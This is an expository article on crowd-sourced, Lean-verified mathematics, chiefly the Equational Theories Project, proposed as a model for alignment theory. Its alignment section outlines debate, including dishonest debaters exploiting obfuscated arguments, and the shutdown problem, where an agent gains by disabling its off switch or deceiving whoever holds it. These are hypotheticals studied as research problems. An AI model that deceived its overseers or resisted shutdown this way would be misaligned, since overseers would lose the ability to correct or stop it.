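# Massively collaborative, machine-assisted mathematics as a model for AI alignment theory

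## Proof assistants, collaborative mathematics and alignment theory

In massively collaborative mathematics, many people, most of them strangers, work together in public on one problem or family of problems. In recent years such projects have come to rely on programs that search for proofs and programs that check them. Alignment theory, the mathematical side of AI safety, studies whether and how people can make AI systems pursue intended goals and accept oversight. It uses definitions and theorems rather than experiments on trained models.

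Alignment theory has many open problems and few people working on them. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in its research agenda that the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists. It called most of these problems "parallelizable and modular", meaning that someone can work on one without waiting for progress on the rest. If so, the methods of the large mathematics projects might carry over, though how far depends on what the software in those projects can check.

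### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of every proof. Lean is the one that most of the large projects use. Microsoft began it in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, and mathematicians later built a shared library of definitions and theorems for it, called Mathlib. Here is a complete Lean theorem, which states that the sum of two even numbers is even:

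```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and declares that a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line holds two assumptions. The first, `ha`, is that there exists a k such that a is twice k, which is what it means for a to be even, and `hb` is the same assumption about b. The third line is the claim that there exists an n such that a + b is twice n. Everything before `:=` is the statement.

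The word `by` opens the proof, which consists of commands called tactics. At every point in a proof there is a goal, which is the statement still to be proved, and a list of facts already available. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares this to a debugging session in which the goal is a failing test. The first `obtain` extracts from the assumption `ha` a number k and the fact `hk` that a = 2k. The second does the same for b and m. The last line supplies k + m as the n that the claim requires and uses `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, to prove that a + b = 2(k + m).

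These tactics do not have to be trustworthy, because each one produces a complete derivation that a small core program, the kernel, checks for validity. The kernel does nothing else, so according to the Lean manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the system as a whole. A faulty `omega` might fail to find a proof, but the kernel would still reject an invalid one. If someone tries to prove 1 ≠ 1 with `decide`, a tactic that evaluates the claim, Lean stops with an error.

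In Lean, a writer can leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`. Lean fills the gap with an axiom, an assumption accepted without proof, and a one-line command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. According to the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs, the list should include no axioms beyond the three that are standard in Lean's logic.

The kernel is itself software and can have bugs. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 28 July describe a bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The developers fixed it in that release. An independently written checker, nanoda, did not have the same bug, although Kumar showed that an attacker could combine the Lean bug with a separate one in nanoda. Such cases are rare, and the usual protection is to check the same proof with several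 kernels written by different programmers.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the theorem above mistakenly declared a and b to be rational numbers, that is, fractions. Lean would then treat k, m and n as fractions too. Every fraction is twice some fraction, so the assumptions would hold for any a and b, and the theorem would no longer be about even numbers. With `omega` replaced by a tactic that handles fractions, the kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the theorem as written is true.

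The error there was in the statement. A formal statement is faithful if it means what the informal claim was supposed to mean, and no kernel can check for that, since the informal claim exists only in people's heads and in prose. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) write in *The Equational Theories Project* that a verified proof of a flawed statement is mathematically meaningless and that human review is the only safeguard. A mistake in a definition does the same damage less visibly, because every theorem that uses the definition inherits it.

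The most striking case so far shows both halves of the problem. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that a machine-generated prose draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge conceded that he was not yet expert in the parts that Claude had worked out.

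On the day the proof was released, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent kernels had also accepted the whole proof, one of them in about 28 minutes.

The statement required a different kind of assurance. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies on the hypothesis already being stated in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. People could check the wording by reading it because the statement is short and its subject is old. Much of alignment theory is new and uses new definitions, so it has no such vetted statements in a library.

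### Programs that find proofs

The word "AI" covers two quite different kinds of program that search for proofs. One kind, the automated theorem prover (ATP), such as Vampire or Prover9, takes a set of axioms and a goal in formal notation and repeatedly applies fixed logical rules until it derives the goal or runs out of time. It contains no language model. ATPs are extremely fast within a narrow area, such as equations in algebra, but they may run forever without an answer, and someone must first put the question into their notation.

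An AI prover is a system built on a language model that writes proofs in prose or in Lean. It can start from a question in ordinary English and draw on anything resembling the mathematics in its training data, but it can also write a fluent argument with a gap in it. Pairing it with a kernel is therefore valuable. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, describes the kernel as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless", whereas the language model is fuzzy and statistical. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive code and recommends stricter checks for both. An AI prover that writes its own formal statements also risks producing a correct proof of something nobody asked about.

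The balance between the two kinds has shifted fast. In slides for a September 2025 talk, fourteen months before the Riemann Hypothesis proof, Bolan and colleagues reported that their project had made crucial use of ATPs, which they called "good old-fashioned AI", while modern machine learning had helped only with things like code completion and visualization tools.

### Polymath and the limits of checking by hand

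In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, proposed on his blog that he would post a problem and "anybody who had anything whatsoever to say about the problem could chip in" (Quanta Magazine, 2026). He called it the Polymath Project. The first problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which Science News' *Mathematics by collaboration* explains in terms of high-dimensional tic-tac-toe. If the board has enough dimensions, any set of cells that fills a fixed share of it, however small, contains a complete line. A long and difficult proof already existed, but Gowers wanted an elementary one, at first only for a special case.

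The first replies came on 1 February. They were written by Jozsef Solymosi of the University of British Columbia, an Arizona high school teacher named Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao of UCLA, according to the news service of the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009). Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments totaling some 170,000 words, according to an account by Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen excerpted in Open Access News (2009). On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident the group had its elementary proof, and that the argument extended to the full theorem.

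ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) counts 15 further formal Polymath projects in the decade that followed. One of them sought the smallest gap between consecutive primes that occurs infinitely often. The participants lowered the proven bound on this gap to 4,680 and then, using methods from James Maynard, to 246.

Calling the first project "massive" was nonetheless an overstatement. Nielsen contrasted the original hope of a massive collaboration with the 23 people he counted as having made notable mathematical contributions in its first seven weeks. Part of the reason is that somebody had to read each comment, judge whether it was right and fit it into the whole. Bolan and colleagues point out that this dependence on human moderators could not have scaled to their own project, which had to verify more than twenty million statements.

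Ordinary joint papers run into the same difficulty much sooner. Bolan and colleagues put the usual number of co-authors at under ten. Such a group can work because its members mostly know and trust each other and can check each other's sections. With ten or more contributors, there is too much material to cross-check, and people who met online have little reason to trust one another's work.

Formal checking removes that limit. If every contribution arrives as a Lean file, a computer can accept or reject it within minutes, whether it comes from a professor, a hobbyist or a program. More than fifty people contributed to the Equational Theories Project this way. People still have to review the definitions and statements, but there are usually far fewer of these than proofs.

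The drawback is that every contribution has to be in Lean. This took little effort in elementary algebra, which Bolan and colleagues chose partly for that reason. They warn that formalization could become the bottleneck in other projects, such as one that had to combine thousands of rough numerical estimates, which Lean handles poorly.

### What alignment theory asks

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Developers would train the systems by having them play this zero-sum game many times. The hope is that honesty will be the winning strategy, so that a judge can reward the right answer even to a question they couldn't have answered alone.

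Whether the hope is justified is a mathematical question once the judge and the debaters each have a defined limit on computation. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks under what conditions such schemes have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. One of the discouraging results is that in some versions of debate, a dishonest player can quickly construct a tangled argument that an honest opponent would need exponentially more time to refute. Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and later versions of debate aim to avoid it.

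The shutdown problem is to design an agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to bring it about. To see why this is hard, suppose the agent maximizes its expected score. Let A be the score it expects if it keeps running, B the score it expects if someone switches it off, and p the probability that someone does. Its expected score is then (1 − p)A + pB. If A is larger than B, the agent gains by lowering p, which it could do by disabling the switch or misleading the person who holds it. If B is larger, the agent gains by raising p, perhaps by behaving badly enough that someone switches it off.

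The agent is indifferent only when A and B are exactly equal, and even then it has no reason to spend effort keeping the switch working. The two numbers also change as the agent learns about the world, so a designer would have to keep them equal in every situation the agent might reach. The theoretical question is whether any rule for forming preferences avoids both kinds of interference and still leaves an agent that does useful work.

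A third group of questions concerns programs that reason about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One possible program for playing this game reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. In an idealized version with no time limit on the search for a proof, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's move depends on the other's. Logicians have precise tools for analyzing such programs, and the question of what any two of them will do has a definite answer.

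### Three formats

These examples differ a lot in how much of the question is already stated mathematically, and the large mathematics projects differ in what they need as a starting point.

An exhaustive survey settles every question in a finite list fixed in advance. The main example is the Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in 2024 to decide which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. The slides by Bolan and colleagues list the features that make a problem promising for such a survey. The problem should split into many loosely connected pieces that need little background, and a machine should be able to check each answer. Both people and programs should be able to contribute, and solving one piece should help with others. The goal should be precise, with a running count of what remains, and there should preferably be an appealing way to draw the results.

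A project to formalize one long proof translates an argument that mathematicians already have on paper into a proof assistant. The organizers write a blueprint, a readable document that breaks the proof into small linked lemmas, and volunteers formalize the lemmas they choose. The Liquid Tensor Experiment of 2021–2022 worked this way. This method does not require a finite list of questions, but it does require an existing proof.

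A problem database requires less at the start. It is a maintained public list of open problems that gives the statement, literature and current status of each. The collection of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős is the model here. The problems need not resemble one another or come with any idea of a solution, but each must be stated clearly enough for a stranger to recognize a solution.

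Some alignment questions seem to fit these formats better than others. Programs that reason about each other seem suited to a survey, since one can list the simple programs and ask what each pair will do. Debate has theorems with proofs on paper and a list of open problems. Other questions lack the agreed statement that all three formats start from. For example, one question listed in UK AISI's research agenda is what formal definitions of honesty might be useful. The answer would be a definition, and a kernel can check that a definition is well-formed but not that it captures honesty.

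## Exhaustive surveys: the Equational Theories Project

The Equational Theories Project studied magmas, one of the simplest structures in algebra. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that takes any two elements of the set and returns an element of the set, with no other conditions. The integers with subtraction form a magma, and so does any finite set with an arbitrary multiplication table.

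An equational law is an equation between two expressions made of variables and ◇, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. A magma satisfies the law if the equation holds for all values of the variables in the magma. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

Some implications take one line to prove. Suppose x ◇ y = x for all x and y, so the operation returns its first input. Then (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ y = x, and x ◇ (y ◇ z) = x. These are the two sides of the associative law, so the law x ◇ y = x implies associativity.

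Commutativity does not imply associativity. The NAND operation on 0 and 1 is a counterexample. In the following table, the row gives the first input and the column the second.

| ◇ | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative. It is not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1. One such magma is enough to refute the claim that commutativity implies associativity.

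True and false implications therefore require different kinds of evidence. If an implication is true, a theorem of Birkhoff guarantees a finite chain of substitutions that turns one side of the second law into the other, so a search that runs long enough will find it. If it is false, a counterexample always exists, but every counterexample may be infinite, in which case a search through finite tables would never end. Logicians have shown that no algorithm can decide every question of this kind. The project covered only finitely many such questions, each with a definite answer, but its participants had no guarantee of finding them all.

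### From 22 million questions to 600,000 results

The order of a law is the number of times ◇ occurs in it. The project covered every law of order four or less. It treated two laws as the same if they differ only in the names of the variables or in which side comes first, and it dropped every law with identical sides except x = x. That leaves 2 laws of order zero, 5 of order one, 39 of order two, 364 of order three and 4,284 of order four, or 4,694 in all. The laws are numbered, with commutativity as E43 and associativity as E4512. The two laws of order zero are x = x (E1), which every magma satisfies, and x = y (E2), which holds only in a magma with a single element.

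Each law might imply any of the 4,693 others, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Most of the answers follow from other answers. Implication is transitive, so if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. It also follows that if A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because otherwise A would imply C too. Another source of answers is duality. Swapping the two inputs of every ◇ turns a law into its dual, and A implies B exactly when the dual of A implies the dual of B.

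The law x = y shows how much work these shortcuts save. Every equation is true in a magma with one element, so x = y implies all 4,694 laws. The project found 1,496 laws, including x = y itself, that are equivalent to it, meaning that each implies the other. Many look nothing like x = y, but some are easy to recognize. For example, x does not appear on the right side of x = y ◇ z, so every element equals y ◇ z, and all elements are therefore equal. Proving that a law implies x = y settles every question about what that law implies. These 1,496 laws account for about 7.0 million of the roughly 8.2 million true implications.

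Bolan and colleagues needed direct Lean proofs of only 10,657 positive results and 586,925 negative ones. Unverified programs outside Lean derive the rest of the table from these by transitivity and duality, because stating all 22 million results as separate theorems would have made the project too slow to compile. One could in principle prove a single Lean theorem that covers the whole table.

### Refuting the false implications

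A single table that satisfies 100 laws and violates the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications. There are 16 possible tables on two elements, 19,683 on three and about 4.3 billion on four. According to the Equational Theories Project's blueprint, there are 178,985,294 magmas with at most four elements, counting relabeled copies as one.

A brute-force search through these small magmas took 165 CPU-hours, or a few days on one ordinary machine, and 524 of the magmas were enough to refute 13,632,566 implications. Bolan and colleagues describe that as 96.3% of the false implications, but by their own counts it is 98.4% of 13,855,357. The 96.3% figure matches the 13,345,053 that they list for magmas of size three.

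This approach became impractical at size five, where there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables. Random sampling didn't help much, because a random table satisfies few laws, and smaller magmas had usually already covered those. Participants had more success with families of magmas that have some structure.

The most productive were linear models, in which x ◇ y = ax + by for fixed numbers a and b. For example, take the numbers 0 to 10, do all arithmetic modulo 11, and let x ◇ y = x + 7y. The law E1286 is x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y). Working outward from the middle:

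- (x ◇ y) ◇ x = (x + 7y) + 7x = 8x + 7y
- ((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
- y ◇ (8x + 3y) = y + 56x + 21y = 56x + 22y = x

The last equality holds because 56 leaves remainder 1 and 22 leaves remainder 0 on division by 11. So this magma satisfies E1286. But x ◇ x = 8x, which equals x only when x is 0, so the magma violates the law x = x ◇ x (E3), and E1286 does not imply E3. Finding such examples requires no insight, since a computer can try different values of the modulus, a and b.

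Some false implications have no finite counterexample. One is the implication from E1648, x = (x ◇ y) ◇ ((x ◇ y) ◇ y), to E206, x = (x ◇ (x ◇ y)) ◇ y. A counterexample on the integers defines x ◇ y as the integer one step from x in the direction away from y, with x ◇ x = x. E1648 holds when x = y because x ◇ x = x. When x ≠ y, p = x ◇ y is one step from x, and q = p ◇ y is one step further in the same direction. Moving one step from p away from q leads back to x, so p ◇ q = x and E1648 holds. E206 fails at x = 1 and y = 0, because 1 ◇ 0 = 2, 1 ◇ 2 = 0, and 0 ◇ 0 = 0 rather than 1.

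In a finite magma, E1648 does imply E206. If p = x ◇ y, then E1648 becomes x = p ◇ (p ◇ y), so p and y determine x. For a fixed y, the map x ↦ x ◇ y therefore sends different elements to different elements, and on a finite set such a map reaches every element. So every element p is x ◇ y for some x, and substituting x = p ◇ (p ◇ y) into p = x ◇ y gives p = (p ◇ (p ◇ y)) ◇ y, which is E206. On the integers, the map can miss elements, since no x gives x ◇ 0 = 1.

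For 820 pairs of laws like this, or possibly 822, the implication is true of finite magmas but false in general. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of language models on the project's questions, mistakenly claims that small finite magmas suffice to refute every false implication. *The Latent Space of Equational Theories* (2026) discusses another such pair, named Asterix and Obelix, as an example of the unfamiliar laws that an exhaustive list brings to people's attention.

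Infinite counterexamples usually came from greedy constructions, which build an infinite table one entry at a time. One of these refutes the implication from E73, x = y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ y)), to E4380, x ◇ (x ◇ x) = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. It starts with the four entries 0 ◇ 0 = 1, 0 ◇ 1 = 2, 0 ◇ 2 = 0 and 1 ◇ 0 = 3. These already violate E4380, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 0) = 0 ◇ 1 = 2 while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 0 = 1 ◇ 0 = 3. The construction then fills in the rest of the table without violating E73.

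To fill in a blank entry a ◇ b, one invents a new element c and sets a ◇ b = c. If b = d ◇ a for some d, then E73 also requires a ◇ c = d, so one fills in that entry too. The construction needs a rule that two different elements x and z never satisfy x ◇ y = z ◇ y = w, because E73 would then require y ◇ (y ◇ w) to equal both x and z. It also needs a rule that x ◇ y never equals y. One then has to prove that both rules still hold after each new entry. If they do, every blank eventually gets filled, and the completed table satisfies E73 but not E4380.

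The difficult part is finding the rules. One starts with the fewest rules that might work, looks for a conflict, adds a rule that prevents it and repeats, with no guarantee that the process will end. ATPs could find rules that the law forced and test whether a proposed extra rule was safe, but some constructions needed extra rules that only a person had thought of. People checking the arguments by hand overlooked special cases, and the ATPs and Lean exposed gaps that sometimes required major changes to the rules. Formalizing such a construction took substantial work, and one greedy refutation (E1516 does not imply E255) was the main subject of a master's thesis by Petracci, a participant in the project.

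### Proving the true implications

The true implications were much easier. Early in the project, a program that simply applied one law to the two sides of another found about 15,000 implications, and transitivity extended these to about four million. Automated theorem provers, mainly Vampire and Prover9, could prove the rest.

To prove that one law implies another, Vampire assumes that the first holds and the second fails for some particular elements, then derives consequences until two of them conflict. For example, it proves that E999, x = y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)), implies E86. Under E999, every element is the result of some ◇, so one can replace z ◇ w with an arbitrary element u and obtain x = y ◇ (u ◇ (y ◇ x)). This is E86, contradicting the assumption that E86 fails for some elements.

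Automated theorem provers can have bugs, so the project did not rely on their verdicts. Vampire can output the steps of its derivation, and participants wrote scripts that turned those steps into Lean proofs for the kernel to check. With default settings, Prover9 can prove every law on the list that a given law implies in at most a second, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer.

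The speed of a search depended heavily on how people set it up. Participants at first lacked the skill with these tools to refute the implication from E1518 to E47, and instead used theory to build a counterexample with 232 elements. The smallest counterexamples turned out to have 15 elements. Given only the two laws, Mace4, a program that searches for finite magmas, needed more than seven hours to rule out size 11. Adding two facts that follow from E1518 in finite magmas cut that to under a second, and a few more such facts made it feasible to search size 15.

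### The last two dozen

The project began on 25 September 2024. By 16 October, only 362 implications remained unknown, less than 0.002% of the total. Resolving these took almost six more months. Variations on the methods above were enough for most, but perhaps two dozen negative results each required a separate, delicate construction.

The hardest implication to refute was from E1729, x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y), to E817, x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). Because y ◇ y occurs in the first law, the participants began with the squares, the elements of the form y ◇ y. They chose a smaller magma as the set of squares, then chose the square of each remaining element. Next they filled in the products of squares with non-squares, and finally the products of non-squares with each other. Variants of the greedy method helped at several of these stages. Finding and formalizing the argument took several months,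 and several people wrote the Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

By 14 April 2025, the project had a Lean proof or refutation for every implication that needed one. Of the 22,033,636 implications, including each law's trivial implication of itself, 8,178,279 (37.12%) are true. The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws.

The order in which the methods arrived affected what people learned. For the law E854, x = x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ (x ◇ z)), participants worked out a theory of how expressions break into factors, and used it to show that E854 does not imply E3316. Others later found finite magmas that also show this. Bolan and colleagues point out that nobody would have developed the theory if those magmas had been found first. They suspect that, because ATPs were used early, people never looked for more interesting proofs of some other implications. A survey like this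 can record whether each implication holds without explaining why. For example, every finite magma that participants found for E1485 has n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n, but they have no proof that this must be so.

### The question left open

The participants also tried to determine which implications hold for finite magmas, and they settled all but one and its mirror image. The unsettled one is whether E677, x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)), implies E255, x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. A greedy construction gives an infinite counterexample, which does not settle the finite case.

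Finite magmas that satisfy E677 are rare. Apart from the one-element magma, the smallest consists of the numbers 0 to 4 with x ◇ y = 2x − y modulo 5, and there are none with six elements. Linear models over finite fields can't show that E677 fails to imply E255, because every one that satisfies E677 also satisfies E255.

Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a discussion thread that he opened for this question, reduced it to something simpler. In a finite magma that satisfies E677, every x has the form y ◇ (something), so multiplying by y on the left reaches every element and therefore never sends two elements to the same place. One can thus cancel y on the left of an equation. Suppose now that for some x there is a y with y ◇ x = x. The argument has three steps:

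1. Replacing y ◇ x by x in E677 gives x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x = y ◇ x too, canceling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y).
2. Putting x for y in E677 gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)).
3. Comparing the two and canceling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x, so y ◇ x = x becomes ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x = x, which is E255 for that x.

Conversely, if E255 holds, then y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x satisfies y ◇ x = x. So a counterexample would be a finite magma that satisfies E677 and contains some x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

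Nobody had found a counterexample, or proved that none exists, when Bolan and colleagues published their report in December 2025. They tentatively conjecture that one exists. The undated manual for *EQ677 Model Searcher*, a program written specifically to look for one, also describes the question as open. The question's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

Work on the question also produced false proofs. A map from a finite set to itself reaches every element exactly when it never sends two elements to the same one. To state this fact in Prover9, a user has to write quantifiers ("for all x", "for all y") separately on each side of the formula. If the user leaves them out, Prover9 applies them to the whole formula, which changes its meaning to something that is not true of finite magmas in general. Participants made this mistake, and Prover9 correctly deduced from the wrong assumption that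 E677 implies E255.

### Language models and a neural network

Some participants had hoped that language models would write many of the proofs, but apart from helping with code, the models publicly available at the time contributed far less than the automated theorem provers. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a system of rewriting rules for the law E3523. Participants verified the system, and it settled every question about what that law implies. For most of the implications that had resisted automation, the models suggested nothing that the participants couldn't already propose.

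The nature of the questions largely explains this. They were already written as equations, the notation ATPs use, and most of the true ones have short proofs that a fast mechanical search can find. Participants could run an ATP on thousands of pairs without supervision and convert the output with a script. A language model would mainly add general mathematical knowledge, which mattered only for the few dozen hard cases, and the models of 2024 were not good enough for those.

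One group of participants trained a small neural network with five convolutional layers to read two laws as strings of characters and predict whether the first implies the second. After training on 60% of the pairs, it was right about 99.7% of the pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy was 98.9% after training on only 0.5% of the pairs, and 92.2% after training on 0.1%.

The figure of 99.7% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that answered "true" whenever the first law is equivalent to x = y, and "false" otherwise, would be right about 94.8% of the pairs by the project's counts. The network still did clearly better, and it had to learn from examples which laws are equivalent to x = y. It was unknown whether the network detected patterns in the equations or partly reconstructed answers through transitivity, because nobody had run the control experiment that participants proposed.

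The network gets about 66,000 pairs wrong, far more than the 362 that were still unknown after three weeks, and it gives no proofs for its answers. Bolan and colleagues think it could guide a larger survey, in which ATPs would begin by trying to prove the implications it marks as true and to refute the others.

### The distillation challenge

Since 2025 the table has served mainly as test material, with a known answer to every question. In *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao announced a competition, designed with Damek Davis and hosted by the SAIR Foundation, to find out how much of the table fits into a short text that a person could read, like the single sheet of notes students are sometimes allowed in an exam.

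In the first stage, contestants wrote a "cheat sheet" of at most 10 kilobytes, which the organizers gave to cheap language models along with true-or-false questions from the project. Without help, such models did no better than guessing, with about half their answers right. Early cheat sheets raised this to 55–60%. Contestants practiced on 1,000 random, fairly easy public problems and another 200 that the organizers had chosen to defeat the obvious strategies. Tao noted that by then frontier AI systems could solve many of the problems, though at a high price and with little insight into where their answers came from.

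The SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* page defines the task as deciding whether one law implies another across every magma. In the second stage, contestants submitted programs that had to back each answer with a Lean proof, within fixed limits on computing resources. The contest's software wrote the formal statement to be proved, so a contestant's program could not substitute a different one.

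*Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes one of the entries, which solved 199 of the 200 problems in the main evaluation and came sixth overall. It tries small tables first and then short chains of substitutions. It then keeps alternating between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample, because either search wastes time when the opposite answer is correct. It turns each promising result into a Lean certificate. Its weak point, like the project's, was problems whose only counterexamples are infinite. It had limited success on these and includes only one ready-made infinite magma (and its mirror image).

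The tools for those cases have also improved. Kissas describes how Janota, Rawson and Schulz use automated theorem provers (ATPs) to build infinite magmas. If an ATP derives everything that follows from a law without reaching a contradiction, the resulting set of equations can describe a counterexample. The three researchers certified the key properties of 261 such systems. The newer Vampire 5.0 can prove every true implication in the table.

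### Other finite lists

Few projects of this kind have produced new theorems. Tao (2025) named only a handful in his slides, and the main one besides the Equational Theories Project was the Busy Beaver Challenge, which ran from 2022 to 2024. It concerned Turing machines, minimal models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. There are only finitely many possible tables for a machine with five states and two symbols. Some of these machines eventually halt when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number, BB(5), is the largest number of steps any of the halting machines takes.

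Volunteers online analyzed about 180 million machines and established that BB(5) is 47,176,870. They checked parts of the analysis in several programming languages and wrote the final formal proof in Coq, another proof assistant. The work had the same asymmetry as the magma project, since running a machine can show that it halts, but showing that it never halts requires an argument. As with laws, no algorithm can settle the question for every machine.

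An unsolved case mattered more for BB(5) than it does for the magma project. Finding the value of BB(5) required analyzing every machine in the list. If even one had remained unanalyzed, the volunteers would have had only a lower bound, because that machine might have run for longer than the record and then halted. The magma project consists of millions of separate answers, so every other entry in its table stands even though nobody has settled whether E677 implies E255 for finite magmas.

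Both lists use definitions that were settled long before the projects began. Nobody had to argue about whether a magma or a Turing machine was the right thing to study, and reviewers could read the formal definitions in minutes. Researchers can't get such definitions from a survey, or learn from it which of its answers matter.

Including the 57,882 laws of order five would raise the number of questions from 22 million to about 3.9 billion. Some of the participants wanted to find every law of order up to eight that by itself characterizes division in a group, the operation that combines x with the inverse of y. Decades earlier, Graham Higman and Bernhard Neumann had found one such law, of order eight. There are 298,012,537 laws of order up to eight, too many to hand to an ATP one by one, so the participants used a filter instead of an exhaustive survey.

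They began with quick tests. For example, a suitable law must have a single variable on one side, and each variable must occur an even number of times. These tests, together with the requirement that the law hold for division in groups, left 5,692 candidates of order eight and 59 of order six. Small magmas that satisfy a candidate law but do not come from a group ruled out all but 213 candidates, which were all of order eight. Prover9 then proved that 179 of these work, in one case after several hours. Another 21 work at least for finite magmas, and 13 remain undecided. None of these results has been formalized in Lean yet.

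## How contributions are divided, checked and merged

In the Equational Theories Project, the organizers needed to keep several volunteers from each spending a week on the same implication, and to process Lean files from dozens of strangers. They took most of their solution from software development, after doing this work by hand had proved laborious in an earlier project.

### Assigning lemmas by hand

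In November 2023 Tao began a project to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. He, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners had just written the proof. The conjecture is about sets of bit strings of a fixed length, added position by position without carrying. Let A be such a set with n elements, and suppose that the sums a + b of its elements take at most Kn different values. If K is small, A must resemble a subgroup, which is a set that contains every sum of its own elements. More precisely, one can cover A with shifted copies of a single subgroup no larger than A, and the number of copies needed is at most a constant times a fixed power of K.

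Tao divided the work through Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. He posted threads listing the outstanding tasks, volunteers replied to claim them, first come, first served, and he wrote each name next to its task. Anyone who got stuck could hand a task back. Bolan and colleagues note that people could take their time without worrying about competition, but the record-keeping took up a lot of the organizer's time.

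A volunteer did not have to understand the whole argument. Tao called this "decoupling" in a post on the social network Mastodon. Someone could prove one lemma without following the global proof, a mathematician who did follow it could edit the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and a Lean expert could improve the definitions without being an expert in the subject. The proof relies on Shannon entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a random variable, and the participants spent much of the first few days settling how to define it in Lean.

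### From claim to merge

The Equational Theories Project automated most of what Tao had done by hand. Tao (2024) announced a first draft of the rules for contributing three days after the launch, in a discussion thread titled *CONTRIBUTING.md*, and Pietro Monticone, another participant, soon expanded them. A task might be to show that commutativity does not imply associativity.

An organizer posts a task on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, and it appears in the "unclaimed" column of a public dashboard. A volunteer writes `claim` under the task, and if nobody else has it, a script assigns it to the volunteer and moves it to the next column. Each person may have only one claimed task at a time and can release it by writing `disclaim`.

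The volunteer then writes a Lean file. For this task it could contain the following theorem, which uses the NAND table from the previous section:

```lean
theorem comm_not_assoc : ∃ op : Bool → Bool → Bool,
    (∀ x y, op x y = op y x) ∧
    ¬ ∀ x y z, op x (op y z) = op (op x y) z :=
  ⟨fun x y => !(x && y), by decide⟩
```

The first three lines state that some operation on the values true and false is commutative but not associative. The last line gives the operation ("not both x and y") and uses `decide` to check every case. The project's real files refer to laws by number, so `Equation43` stands for the commutative law.

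Next the volunteer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the file to the project's main copy, and links it to the task with another comment. A script accepts the link only from the person who claimed the task. GitHub's servers then build the project with the new file, and the kernel checks the proof.

A successful build doesn't guarantee that every entry has been checked. Lean keeps a list, called the environment, of everything it has accepted so far, and for efficiency it allows a file to add entries without checking them. The project therefore ran lean4checker, which sends every entry in the finished list through the kernel again. The project also ran lean4lean, a separate kernel written in Lean itself. Bolan and colleagues believe that no project had used lean4lean this way before.

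The project also rejected any theorem that relied on an axiom outside a small trusted set. Otherwise, someone could appear to settle the project's last open question by adding a one-line axiom stating that E677 implies E255 for finite magmas, and the file would build without errors.

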